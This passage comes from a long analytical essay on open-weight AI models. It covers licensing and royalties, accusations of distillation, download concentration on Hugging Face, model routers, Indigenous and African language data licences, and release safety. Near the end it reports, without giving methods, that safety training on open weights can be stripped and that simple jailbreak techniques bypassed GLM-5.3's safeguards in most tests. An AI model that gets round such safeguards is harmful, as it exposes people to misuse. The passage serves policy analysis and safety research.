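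The threshold is based on a company's total revenue, regardless of how much it earns from Kimi. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, points out that a start-up earning $19 million entirely from selling models would owe nothing, while a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue would need an agreement from its first sale. This protects small hosts and charges the companies that gain most from free models. However, the income was still small in August. SiliconFlow, which the article describes as China's largest independent seller of tokens, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025, well below the limit.

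Royalties also take away part of what makes open-weight models cheap. A host that spends *c* on serving a million tokens and gives up a fraction *r* of its revenue has to charge at least

$$p = \frac{c}{1-r}$$

to avoid a loss. At 30 percent, that is 43 percent more than it would have to charge without the royalty. Several hosts already sell K3 at or near Moonshot's own price, even though their costs must differ. 腾讯科技 found no evidence that Moonshot sets their prices, but these hosts are clearly not undercutting it by much.

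Other developers keep a permissive licence and earn more from their own services. DeepSeek raised its prices in August and left V4 Pro under the MIT licence. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, raised its API prices by 83 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and API use still grew by 400 percent. This can work while demand is growing quickly and rival hosts are short of chips. If chips become plentiful, rival hosts could take the developers' customers by charging less.

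Governments can cover part of the cost. Mozilla describes China and its neighbours as treating open-source AI as a cornerstone of national strategy. Government support can keep a developer going when sales don't, but the developer then depends on the government's priorities, which may change. If Chinese developers receive such support, Chinese taxpayers are helping to pay for low prices abroad, though we can't tell from a national strategy how much money any one developer receives.

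A group of companies could also share the cost. Ten insurers, for example, could each contribute $10 million to a $100 million model. But if they published the weights, an eleventh insurer would get the same model for nothing, so each of the ten would have a reason to wait for the others to pay. The group could offer its members benefits such as early access or a say in which languages and documents the model learns from. Members who gain enough from a model suited to their work might pay even if outsiders benefit too. The Swiss consortium that published its model in full avoided much of this problem by using public supercomputers.

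### Training on a rival's answers

A developer can cut its costs by training its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. This is normal in machine learning when the stronger model's owner agrees. DeepSeek made its smaller R1 models by training Qwen and other open-weight models on answers from the full-sized R1.

The dispute is about distilling a closed model without permission. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist. According to 字母榜, Moonshot denied the accusation and said K3 improved because of the company's own changes to the model's architecture.

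The dates suggest limits to what Moonshot could have copied. If Fable 5 was the model in question, it had been on public sale for a total of less than three weeks when Moonshot introduced K3 in mid-July, because Anthropic had to withdraw it soon after its release. That is long enough to collect millions of answers for the last stages of training, but much too short to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch. We can't tell from either company's position how much those answers would have added.

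Closed developers have a fair complaint about free-riding. A company gains less from expensive research if a competitor can collect the resulting solutions through its API and give away a model that imitates them. If the company lost enough revenue this way, it would invest less in research, and its imitators would have less to copy. Open developers that rely heavily on distillation would therefore have low costs only as long as someone else kept paying for the research.

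On the other hand, closed developers trained their own models on the work of writers and programmers, mostly without asking or paying them. Their sales have kept growing while open-weight models have improved, so any copying has not yet removed their reason to invest. A ban on training with other models' answers would hurt small developers most, since many use such answers to make up for having little data.

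Lambert notes that the conditions in Meta's new licence also apply to Muse Spark Open's output, which leaves it unclear whether a company can safely train another model on that output. A start-up that wants to do so would be safer with a model under the MIT or Apache licence, since neither restricts how a model's output is used.

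## How concentration returns around open models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running it takes chips and servers, and earning money from it takes customers. If a few companies control the hardware and the access to customers, free models may simply bring them more business. Critics made this argument in 2023, when open models were much weaker. Later events and download records can help test it.

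### The case that openness can strengthen large companies

In *Open (for Business)* (2023), Widder, Whittaker and West observed that the loudest calls to exempt open models from regulation came from the same technology companies that those models supposedly threatened. They accept that the most open projects let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend powerful models, but argue that openness is necessary and not sufficient for fair competition, because a competitor also needs computing power, data, labour and a way to reach customers. *Nature* published a later version of the argument in 2024.

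Widder and colleagues argue that only a few large companies have the computing power to build and deploy large models from start to finish, and that even non-corporate projects usually rent machines from them. DeepSeek and Moonshot weaken this premise, since both trained models close to the frontier despite being far smaller than Google. The group of companies that can build large models is still small, though. In the first seven months of 2026, most American open models with more than 100 billion weights were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article about a Hugging Face report. The article names only three American developers with major original models of that size: Nvidia, Thinking Machines Lab and Arcee AI.

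Widder and colleagues also argue that openness doesn't lower the cost of running large models. They are right about the hardware, as Moonshot found when it had to turn away new subscribers. The argument applies less to what customers pay, because hosts of the same open-weight model compete with one another. The premise about data has weakened for general text, because a new developer can take it from shared datasets or other models' answers, but it has not weakened for private records.

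The labour argument is that a company can release a model, set the standards for using it and benefit from the unpaid work of people who improve it. Volunteers have built a great deal around Alibaba's Qwen, but the beneficiary can change. In 2023 the obvious one was Meta, which had just released Llama 2, yet by September 2025 Qwen had overtaken Llama in total downloads. The premise about distribution has held up best, since a few companies lead in the services that connect open models with their users.

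Even if every premise were true, together they would show only that open models aren't enough to disperse power. Openness strengthens a large company only if it gains more from extra demand for its chips, servers or software than it loses to free competition. Nvidia almost certainly does, but OpenAI has much more to lose because it mainly sells access to closed models. Widder and colleagues make a stronger but conditional claim, that open AI could concentrate power further if nobody checks the large companies and their lobbying shapes the rules.

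### Who publishes the models people download

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) measures concentration among open models using Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per day, to remove repeated automatic downloads, and excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models account for 2.2 billion downloads, 97.6 percent of the total.

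Old models were another problem. Automatic tests for vLLM, a program for running models, keep downloading a small, outdated Meta model that hardly anyone uses. To follow trends in developers' shares, the researchers therefore counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. They also credited downloads of a derivative to the developer of the original model.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 percent of open-model downloads. By 2025 their share was marginal, and the share of developers outside the top 20 had grown from 20 percent to more than half. Much of this change followed the 2022 release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, when thousands of people began making versions of it for particular artistic styles.

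The Herfindahl-Hirschman index also fell, most steeply in early 2024, then rose again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen grew. Longpre and colleagues give its starting values in 2021 as around 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers. They probably swapped the two figures. The three largest developers have a combined share of at most 60 percent, so the developers' index can't exceed 0.36.

The 2025 rise in concentration started from a low level. In the last year of the data, the squared shares of the ten most downloaded publishers add up to 463 points on the 10,000-point scale. No other publisher had more than 2.2 percent of downloads, so the rest could add at most 103 points combined. The total is about what 20 equal-sized publishers would produce.

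However, that calculation credits each download to whoever uploaded the file. The largest publisher, with 16.4 percent of downloads compared with 9.6 percent for DeepSeek, was a community account connected with LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer. The account mostly repackages other developers' models. One common method is quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing each weight with less precision. Three repackaging groups together had over 22 percent of downloads. This probably gives them little power, because repackaging a model takes far less computation than training one and a permissive licence lets anyone do it.

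The same study found a sharp drop in openness about data. Models whose developers had disclosed their training data and made it available accounted for 79.3 percent of downloads up to 2022, but only 39.8 percent in 2025. These percentages come from a smaller sample of 2,875 popular models, which trained annotators checked by hand. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source also requires the training code, so Longpre and colleagues are too generous in calling the models with disclosed data "truly open source". Without the data, people can adapt a popular model but would struggle to build a replacement if its developer stopped updating it.

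### Qwen's lead among language models

Image generators and search tools account for many of the downloads in that study. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) is limited to about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion to 723 million, and Qwen alone had 942 million.

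Qwen's lead was even larger among new derivatives, excluding copies that only change the file format. In February 2026, 69 percent of these derivatives were based on a Qwen model, up from 1 percent in January 2024, and 11 percent were based on a Meta model. These two shares alone add about 4,880 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, roughly ten times the index for publishers' shares of downloads across all kinds of recent models. Developers who adapt language models therefore rely heavily on one company's work, even though open models in general come from many publishers.

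The lead has changed hands quickly, though. The French company Mistral had 57 percent of new derivatives in December 2023, and Meta had 44 percent in August 2024. Shares of open-model use on OpenRouter changed even faster. DeepSeek fell from 75.6 percent of tokens in June 2025 to 31.1 percent in January 2026, when a model Xiaomi had released the previous month had 27.2 percent. Meta's share fell from 37.4 percent to zero in seven months. These figures cover only the ten most used open models each month, so zero means none of Meta's models made the list.

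Counts of Qwen's derivatives also vary by source. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that people had made more than 300,000. Hugging Face counted 151,448 in its report that summer, according to Constellation Research, and 凤凰网 reported that the number had passed 170,000 by the end of November. The spring edition of Hugging Face's report shows how such gaps arise. It lists 113,000 derivatives for the Qwen family, but more than 200,000 if every model tagged with Qwen's name is included.

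### Downloads, use and control

In the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻, 1.5 percent of Hugging Face's model repositories (the folders that hold a model's files) accounted for 99.2 percent of downloads. That share is about 44,000 of 2.96 million repositories, so it doesn't by itself show a near monopoly. Most of the others attracted little interest, since 85.6 percent of all models have had fewer than 200 downloads.

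Another widely available figure, the 49.6 percent of downloads that the spring report attributes to the 200 most popular models, looks like a mistake. Longpre and colleagues give that percentage for their whole sample of 2,875 models, which includes every model that was in the top 200 in any of 265 weeks. The spring report seems to give the whole sample's share as that of a weekly top 200.

Downloads are also a poor measure of use. A student's test program might add 365 downloads a year by fetching the same small model every day, while a bank can download a large model once, copy it to its own servers and use it to answer millions of customers. The most extreme example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that helps software search text by meaning. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, but only 5,156 users had marked it as a favourite. Among models whose size is known, those with fewer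 than 1 billion weights account for 83 percent of downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent.

Lambert and Brand acknowledge these problems but argue that all the available usage data show the same trends. The data do consistently show a shift from American to Chinese models, but the leading company depends on the measure, since Qwen leads in downloads while DeepSeek led on OpenRouter.

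A popular open-weight model also gives its developer less control than an equally popular closed one. Suppose the insurance start-up expects to buy *T* million tokens over the next year, and changing suppliers would cost it *S*. Its current supplier can then charge only this much more per million tokens than an equally good alternative:

$$\text{extra charge} \le \frac{S}{T}$$

If the start-up needs 1.2 billion tokens and would have to spend $6,000 retesting its product with another model, the developer of a closed model can charge it up to $5 extra per million tokens. With an open-weight model, the start-up could keep the model and move to another host. If the move costs $100 in engineering time, its current host can charge only about $0.08 extra per million tokens. Customers could shop around this carefully, but the weak response to hosts' price cuts on OpenRouter suggests that many don't.

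Alibaba still has some influence over people who build on Qwen, because it decides which sizes and languages to offer next and under what licence. The analyst firm theCUBE Research argues that a model family covering every size can become a standard, since developers can move from a small model on a laptop to a large hosted one in the same family. If Alibaba stopped publishing new models, developers would keep the ones they had, but those would gradually fall behind.

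### Chips and cloud computing

Nvidia dominates the GPU market and has also become one of the most active publishers of models. Nvidia and its competitor AMD each created more than 200 model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, far more than any other organisation. Hugging Face notes that many of these releases are optimised for the publisher's own chips, so the models also showcase the hardware.

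Open weights also make it easier to leave Nvidia. A customer who wants to run Claude on a different chip has to wait for Anthropic to support it, but any competent engineer can convert an open-weight model. AMD has uploaded many converted versions of very large models, and Chinese developers release models with support for Chinese chips. In the spring of 2026, however, most models on Hugging Face still worked best on Nvidia's GPUs.

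Whether users can avoid the large cloud companies depends mostly on the size of the model. The memory needed to hold the weights, in bytes, is

$$\text{memory} = \frac{\text{number of weights} \times \text{bits per weight}}{8}$$

Developers usually publish each weight in 16 bits or fewer, and quantisation can often reduce this to 4 bits with a modest loss of quality. At 4 bits, a model with 30 billion weights needs 15 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold. In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model of about this size whose compressed version takes up less than 20 gigabytes. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits.

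People have nevertheless made a version of Kimi K3 in GGUF, a file format for running models on one's own hardware, and enthusiasts can spread such a model over several machines. The number of GGUF repositories grew by 464 percent in seven months, while model repositories overall grew by 21.5 percent. Most people still run much smaller models. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights, according to Longpre and colleagues, although a few very large ones pulled the mean up to 20.8 billion.

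Companies that want the strongest open models will mostly rent servers, or buy from an inference provider that may itself rent them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which lead the cloud market, can earn money whichever model their customers choose. Moonshot is trying to recover some of that income by demanding a share of their revenue from Kimi K3. How much it gets will depend on whether the three companies think their customers would accept another model instead.

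### Model hosts, routing services and agents

Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million public models and is the first place many developers look for one. It could use that position to remove a model, promote some developers over others or charge for downloads. But weights are ordinary files, and other sites such as ModelScope distribute them. A developer who dislikes Hugging Face's terms can publish elsewhere with little work, although fewer people may find the model.

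Hugging Face's information advantage is harder to copy. Outsiders can see a model's downloads only for the past 30 days, so Longpre and colleagues needed the company's internal records for *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Four of the nine people who wrote the paper work at Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand also relied on the company for historical data. This research made the download history public, but future studies of concentration will depend on whether the company keeps sharing it.

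Routing services have a similar advantage and more influence over purchases. A router receives a customer's request and can choose the model and the host that runs it based on price, speed and task difficulty. According to 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, analysts at the bank UBS found in June 2026 that about 60 percent of companies had limited their AI spending in some way, and described routing as the main technique for saving tokens.

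The payments company Stripe agreed in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter, which offers more than 400 models from over 80 inference providers. On 10 November, Stripe (2026) announced that it had completed the purchase. Neither company disclosed the price. SiliconANGLE's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* (2026) compares the prices reported in the press, which range from above $7 billion to above $8 billion.

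Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* calls OpenRouter a "strategic control point" because companies find, choose, measure and pay for AI services there. Stripe already handles payments and billing for many AI companies, so with OpenRouter it could see both what a start-up charges its customers and what the start-up spends on models. It could also favour hosts that pay for prominence, or offer a discount to companies that use both services.

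OpenRouter's co-founder, Alex Atallah, said when the deal was announced that developers need a "neutral layer" to manage many models. Stripe has a commercial reason to keep OpenRouter neutral, since it doesn't train a leading model and customers can leave fairly easily. They can use Vercel's competing service or Nvidia's free routing software, NeMo Switchyard, and large companies can contract directly with hosts. By the earlier formula, this low switching cost leaves Stripe little room to overcharge. The risk would grow if companies came to rely on Stripe's combined records of spending and income, which would be harder to move.

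The purchase also lets Stripe decide whether to keep publishing OpenRouter's public rankings, which provide much of the evidence that customers have switched to open-weight models. Orrick, the law firm that represented OpenRouter in the sale, calls the rankings a key source of industry data.

Agent software is a more serious challenge for open models because the leading programs that find and use them come from companies that mainly sell closed ones. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for 44.4 percent of agent visits to Hugging Face and OpenAI's Codex for 20.8 percent. Their combined share was 65 percent, down from 78 percent in April. These programs can search for a model, download a dataset and run a job without a person choosing each item. There is no evidence that either program steers users away from competitors' models, but their default choices could have a large effect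 if users rarely check them.

An agent can also be harder to replace than the model inside it. After a year, the insurance start-up's agent might have access to the email and claims systems, permission to approve small payments, and a memory of hundreds of exceptions to company rules. If all this is kept in Anthropic's service, GLM's free weights don't help much. If the start-up keeps the memory and connections in software it controls, it can replace the model after a round of testing. Where a company keeps its agent's memory and connections may affect its independence more than whether its first model is open or closed.

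### The Android precedent

Google made Android's code public in 2008 for any phone maker to use for free, but kept its app store and several other services closed. The European Commission found in 2018 that phone makers who wanted the store had to install Google Search and the Chrome browser, and had to promise not to sell any device with a version of Android that Google hadn't approved. A company could legally change the code, as Amazon did for its Fire tablets, but few phone makers could do without the store.

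In 2019, American trade restrictions cut Huawei off from Google's apps and services on new phones. Huawei could still use Android's open code, but its phone sales outside China fell sharply, which showed how much it had depended on the closed apps and services. A company that gave away a good model could gain similar power if customers also needed its closed agent software and it supplied that software only to those who used the approved model.

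No developer of a leading open model today has the position Google had with Android. Google controlled both Android and the store that made it valuable, whereas Alibaba doesn't control most of the chips, clouds or agent software that people outside China use with Qwen. Android also benefited from a strong network effect, because its many users attracted developers, whose apps attracted more users. A model takes instructions in ordinary language, so the insurance start-up can try the same instructions on Qwen, GLM or Kimi. Android has dominated the market for phones other than Apple's for more than a decade, while the lead among open language models passed between Mistral, Meta and Alibaba within about two years.

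The comparison fits companies that own a scarce complement to open models better than companies that lead in downloads. Nvidia can give away models that run best on its chips, and Meta could publish a model while keeping its best agent features inside its own apps. Android's history in China suggests that competitors could limit that power by building their own complements. Google's app store wasn't available there, so phone makers such as Xiaomi and Huawei used the open code and built their own stores.

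## Who gains access: languages, regions and communities

Xiaomi and Huawei could build their own app stores because they had hundreds of millions of potential customers in China. Only about 190,000 people can hold a conversation in te reo Māori, the Indigenous language of New Zealand, so few software companies have a commercial reason to serve them. Open models could matter most to communities like this, which can use them to build software that companies don't provide.

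Policymakers call this inclusive innovation, a term vague enough to fit almost any project. We can test the claim more easily by asking who can use a model, who can adapt it, who earns from it and who decides its rules. The answers often differ. A farmer may be able to use a free app but have no say in what it does, and a founder may be allowed to adapt an open-weight model but have no server to do it on.

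### Te Hiku Media's speech models

Te Hiku Media is a charity and radio station that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand. Its archive includes about 1,000 hours of recordings of native Māori speakers, some of them born in the 19th century. Transcribing the archive by hand was slow, so in 2016 Te Hiku began working on speech recognition. It later asked the public to read phrases aloud. More than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and provided over 300 hours of speech, according to Lee's article on Nvidia's website, *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

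*Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and other Te Hiku staff, describes how Te Hiku used the recordings. Te Hiku trained its first model on nearly 400 hours of labelled speech with DeepSpeech, open-source software from Mozilla. A later model, which also recognises New Zealand English, uses Nvidia's free NeMo toolkit. It is based on a design with 120 million weights, compared with 1.55 billion in the largest versions of Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech model. At 16 bits per weight, the smaller design takes up 240 megabytes, which is small enough for a phone.

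The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of words in the correct transcript, and *S*, *D* and *I* count the words the model gets wrong, leaves out and adds. Te Hiku's error rate fell from 27 to 10 percent on a benchmark it made from recordings of 37 people. Te Hiku distrusted FLEURS, a popular multilingual benchmark, because its Māori part has only four speakers, two with poor pronunciation, reading sentences translated from Wikipedia.

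As Te Hiku's model got better at transcribing elders' speech, it got worse on the FLEURS benchmark. Te Hiku mainly wanted to transcribe its elders, and FLEURS contains no speech like theirs. Still, an organisation that designs its own test can make its results look good. The model is less accurate when people mix Māori and English; Lee reports 82 percent accuracy for mixed speech and 92 percent for Māori alone.

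### A licence that keeps control with the speakers

Outsiders use these tools through an API governed by Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, which is named after a Māori word that roughly means guardianship. Te Hiku remains the guardian of the tools, and anyone who submits a recording remains the guardian of that recording. According to *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024), users must sign a legally binding agreement not to use the API for surveillance or tracking, to build collections of Māori language data, to mine Māori data, or for anything else that conflicts with Māori control of that data.

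Users of Rongo, Te Hiku Media's Māori pronunciation app, agree to make Te Hiku the guardian of their recordings. Te Hiku may train models on them, but only for purposes that fit its values and help the language.

An ordinary open licence would remove most of these protections. Suppose Te Hiku had published its 400 hours of recordings under Creative Commons Attribution (CC BY), which lets anyone copy, change and sell a work if they credit its source. A large company could have trained a Māori-language tutor on the recordings and sold subscriptions to the people who donated them. Te Hiku couldn't have demanded a share or withdrawn its permission. It also argues in its licence that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public goods, so by simply opening access "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally in the modern world".

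Mozilla's report on open-source AI opens with Te Hiku, whose models are closed in the G7's terms. Te Hiku relied on other people's open software but chose not to offer its own work on the same terms. That choice keeps decisions with an organisation that speakers own, but makes the work somewhat harder for others to adapt. Even a Māori-speaking founder needs Te Hiku's agreement to use the API to build a new speech collection.

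Five northern tribes also don't represent every Māori speaker, and Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark favours the far north's dialect. Free tools make it feasible for others to build their own. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a synthetic voice that Keegan and Eng made from less than eight hours of good recordings, although developers typically recommend hundreds. The voice uses Piper, a program that runs offline, and had a word error rate of 6.78 percent. The Waikato Herald reports that it speaks the dialect of the Waikato-Maniapoto region and that its makers designed it as a template for other tribes.

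### Diagnosing cassava disease without a signal

Cassava, a starchy root, is a staple food in much of Africa, and two viral diseases badly damage it. Farmers can limit the spread by removing infected plants early, but they must first recognise the symptoms, and few can ask an expert. PotatoPro's *Smartphone app Nuru helps farmers control potato and sweetpotato diseases* reports one government farm adviser per 1,000 farmers in some African countries and one per 5,000 to 10,000 in others.

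PlantVillage Nuru is a free phone app from Penn State University, the UN's food agency and several agricultural research centres. A farmer points the camera at an unhealthy leaf, and the app draws boxes around the symptoms it finds. After several leaves, it diagnoses the plant and gives treatment advice. The model runs entirely on the phone. Its developers trained it on only 2,756 specialist-labelled photographs of cassava leaves from coastal Tanzania.

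Nuru's developers initially reported up to 98 percent accuracy in the field, in Scientific American's *Protecting Cassava from Disease*. *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru* (Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues, 2020) later reported that the app identified symptoms correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 58 percent for farm advisers and 18 to 31 percent for farmers. In the field, its accuracy rose to between 74 and 88 percent when it examined six leaves on each plant.

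Some of the evaluators worked for organisations that had developed Nuru. The human participants also had only 15 seconds to judge each projected photograph, which is harder than inspecting plants in one's own field. Even so, an app that is wrong a third of the time could be better than the help most farmers get, provided they check several leaves before pulling up a plant.

Figures for Nuru's accuracy are easier to find than those for its reach. According to CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, the team connected it to a text-message service in 2020 to spread its advice further in Kenya. Farmers with a suitable phone can use Nuru free and may earn more from a healthier crop. The research organisations decide which diseases and languages it covers. At the time of the evaluation, it worked in several languages, including English and Swahili, and the team was adding voice commands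 for people who can't read.

### African languages and the people who fund them

None of Africa's more than 2,000 languages is among the 34 most used on the internet, according to the Sierra Leone Telegraph's *Masakhane Hub announces funding to bridge the AI gap* (2026). Developers can't scrape text that isn't online, so someone has to pay to record and transcribe speech.

Google paid for one of the largest collections of African-language speech. *WAXAL* (Siyavora and Diack, 2026) reports that it contains about 1,846 hours of transcribed speech and 565 hours of studio-quality recordings, covering 27 languages with more than 100 million speakers. African universities and community organisations collected the data and own it. They and Google publish it under CC BY, so even as owners, they can't charge companies for using it or stop them from doing so.

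The Masakhane African Languages Hub, based in Kenya, grew out of a network of African researchers who work on language technology. In 2026 it ran the LINGUA Africa grant programme with Microsoft, Google's charitable arm and the Gates Foundation. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists 26 winning projects covering more than 50 languages, including a speech dataset on maternal health in Uganda and a Krio telemedicine app in Sierra Leone. Five recipients are based outside Africa. Demand for funding far exceeds supply, and the hub received over 800 applications in its third funding round.

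Each project could apply for up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in computing credits, according to iAfrica. Credits would make up more than 60 percent of the maximum grant, and they normally have to be spent with the cloud company that issues them. A project that used them would therefore become a customer of a large cloud company, and it would need new funding when the credits ran out.

### What free weights leave scarce

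The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, finds that 100 companies account for over 40 percent of the world's business spending on research and development. China and the United States hold about two thirds of patents in frontier technologies. These figures cover much more than AI, so they only roughly indicate who can train a model. UNCTAD recommends open data and open-source software, but also a shared international computing facility.

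A well-funded charity can afford the hardware to train a small speech model. Te Hiku trained its models on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs in what its technology chief, Keoni Mahelona, called a "derelict, rundown, musky-smelling building". If each GPU drew 400 watts, together they would use about 77 kilowatt-hours a day before cooling, and a power cut could interrupt training. Running a finished model can take much less hardware and electricity. Mahelona (2022) reports in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* that Te Hiku's pronunciation checker runs on the user's own device and needs 40 milliseconds to process each second of speech.

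Money and skilled people are harder to replace. A slide in the same presentation by Mahelona lists $15 million in funding. According to RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024), a government science fund is supporting the project for seven years from 2020, so that support is due to end around 2027. Te Hiku also needed staff who could understand elders' speech. One person transcribed each recording and a senior language expert reviewed it, work that no downloaded model could have done at the start.

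In the developer survey by SlashData and Mozilla, open models were more widely used than closed ones in every region except South America and Western Europe. The table shows the share of developers in four regions who named each obstacle to using open models.

| Obstacle | North America | Greater China | South Asia | South America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of infrastructure or computing | 26% | 29% | 28% | 28% |
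| Security, privacy or compliance | 27% | 18% | 39% | 28% |
| Lack of specialised support | 16% | 21% | 31% | 23% |
| Difficulty comparing models | 17% | 14% | 23% | 26% |
| No major obstacle | 21% | 16% | 5% | 4% |

Complaints about cost hardly vary by region despite the differences in income, probably because the survey reached only people who were already building with AI and missed those who couldn't afford to start. Support varies much more, so expertise may be a bigger regional problem than the cost figures suggest.

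The survey cannot support conclusions about Africa, because none of the eight regions in its breakdown is African and those regions account for 1,409 of its 1,411 respondents.

### Free material for rich companies

Many people who collect African language data worry that open licences turn their work into free material for foreign companies. In *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context*, Creative Commons reports this concern from its own discussions, even though it wrote the licences. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing*, adds that when everyone gets the same terms, large companies can release a product, and perhaps take the market, before local developers have found the money to begin.

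Two African licences are meant to prevent this by setting different terms for different users. The terms of the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) depend on whether the user's country is rich, while those of the Esethu licence, from the South African company Lelapa AI, depend on whether the user is African. According to Lelapa AI's *A Global First*, fees from non-African companies pay for new data. The table compares both licences with CC BY.

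| Licence | Example | Company in Kenya | Company in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC BY | WAXAL | Free, with credit | Free, with credit |
| NOODL | DhoNam, speech in Dholuo | Free, with credit, if it shares adaptations on the same terms | Must first provide a benefit chosen by the data's provider |
| Esethu | ViXSD, speech in isiXhosa | Free | Pays for commercial use |

Under NOODL, the benefit can be money, access to computers, training or a role in developing the product. People who helped create DhoNam chose the licence in workshops, which meets the test of whether contributors decide the rules. But NOODL draws a crude line between countries by giving easy terms to users in any country that the World Bank doesn't class as high-income. Tarkowski points out that in April 2026 this included China, home to some of the largest AI companies. An American company might also be able to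 use the data on these terms through a subsidiary in Nairobi.

Restrictions can hurt the people they are meant to help. Among the LINGUA Africa winners, Crails works on Luganda from the United States and KmerAI works on Cameroonian languages from France. Under NOODL, both would owe the data's provider a benefit, just as Google would. Unclear terms are another problem. Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026), a Ugandan collection of radio clips, uses NOODL, which has no general ban on commercial use, but describes its data as intended for research and non-commercial use. A founder in Kampala who reads that would probably look elsewhere or pay a lawyer to find out whether commercial use is allowed.

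A fee also works only if the buyer needs that particular dataset. ViXSD competes with Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0*, a collection of isiXhosa speech that anyone may use for free. Lelapa AI can therefore charge a foreign company only for what ViXSD adds. The foreign company may also decide not to support a language with few paying customers, so speakers would get neither the fee nor the product.

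I think licence conditions are most justified when recordings are hard to replace and a large company wants to serve the language. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers, which gives its data collectors bargaining power. For a small language that no company plans to support, an open licence costs speakers less income and makes it more likely that somebody will build something. That doesn't settle whether Te Hiku should license its recordings openly, because its elders' voices are valuable to their descendants whatever the market would pay.

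Communities don't always get to choose the terms on which their data is shared. According to Tarkowski, funders in Africa typically require grant recipients to give up all rights in their data. One of the Masakhane Hub's funding calls requires open licences such as CC BY, according to a fundsforNGOs listing.

### Have communities enforced their licences?

No community seems to have won a court case under any of these licences. The licences are hard to enforce against companies that don't disclose their training data. Mozilla supported NOODL's development and later commissioned a report from Tarkowski, who treats the licence's enforceability as an open question. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective rights.

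Because Te Hiku runs an API, it can refuse access to anyone who won't sign its licence and cut off users who break it. A group that publishes a dataset can do neither once people have copies. However, the API doesn't stop a company from training on Māori speech it finds elsewhere. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) presents OpenAI's Whisper as an example of colonisation, but the licence gives Te Hiku no obvious claim against a company that never signed it.

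The clearest successes come from partners who agreed to the terms voluntarily. A New Zealand government team asked Te Hiku's permission to use its licence for cultural material, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. RNZ, the public broadcaster, opened its archive for AI development for the first time when it let Te Hiku train on old recordings. Under their agreement, nobody may profit from access to the recordings or reuse them in ways the parties haven't agreed to. RNZ is supplying the recordings in stages so it can withhold the next batch if Te Hiku breaks the agreement.

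## Safety, responsibility and rules on releasing models

Unlike RNZ, which can withhold its recordings, a developer that has published a model's weights can't keep them from people who want to misuse the model. This hardly matters for most models, because they can't do much harm, but it matters a great deal for the few that can help people break into computer systems or, perhaps before long, make biological weapons.

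### What a developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers, fix weak safeguards and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. People can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor them.

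Anthropic withdrew its two strongest models in June 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that a government order required a licence for any foreigner to access them. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off worldwide. Nobody could have done that to GLM-5.2 once people had copies of its weights.

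Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. Some developers also put little effort into such training. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of its successor, GLM-5.3. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of open-weight models.

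### What outsiders gain

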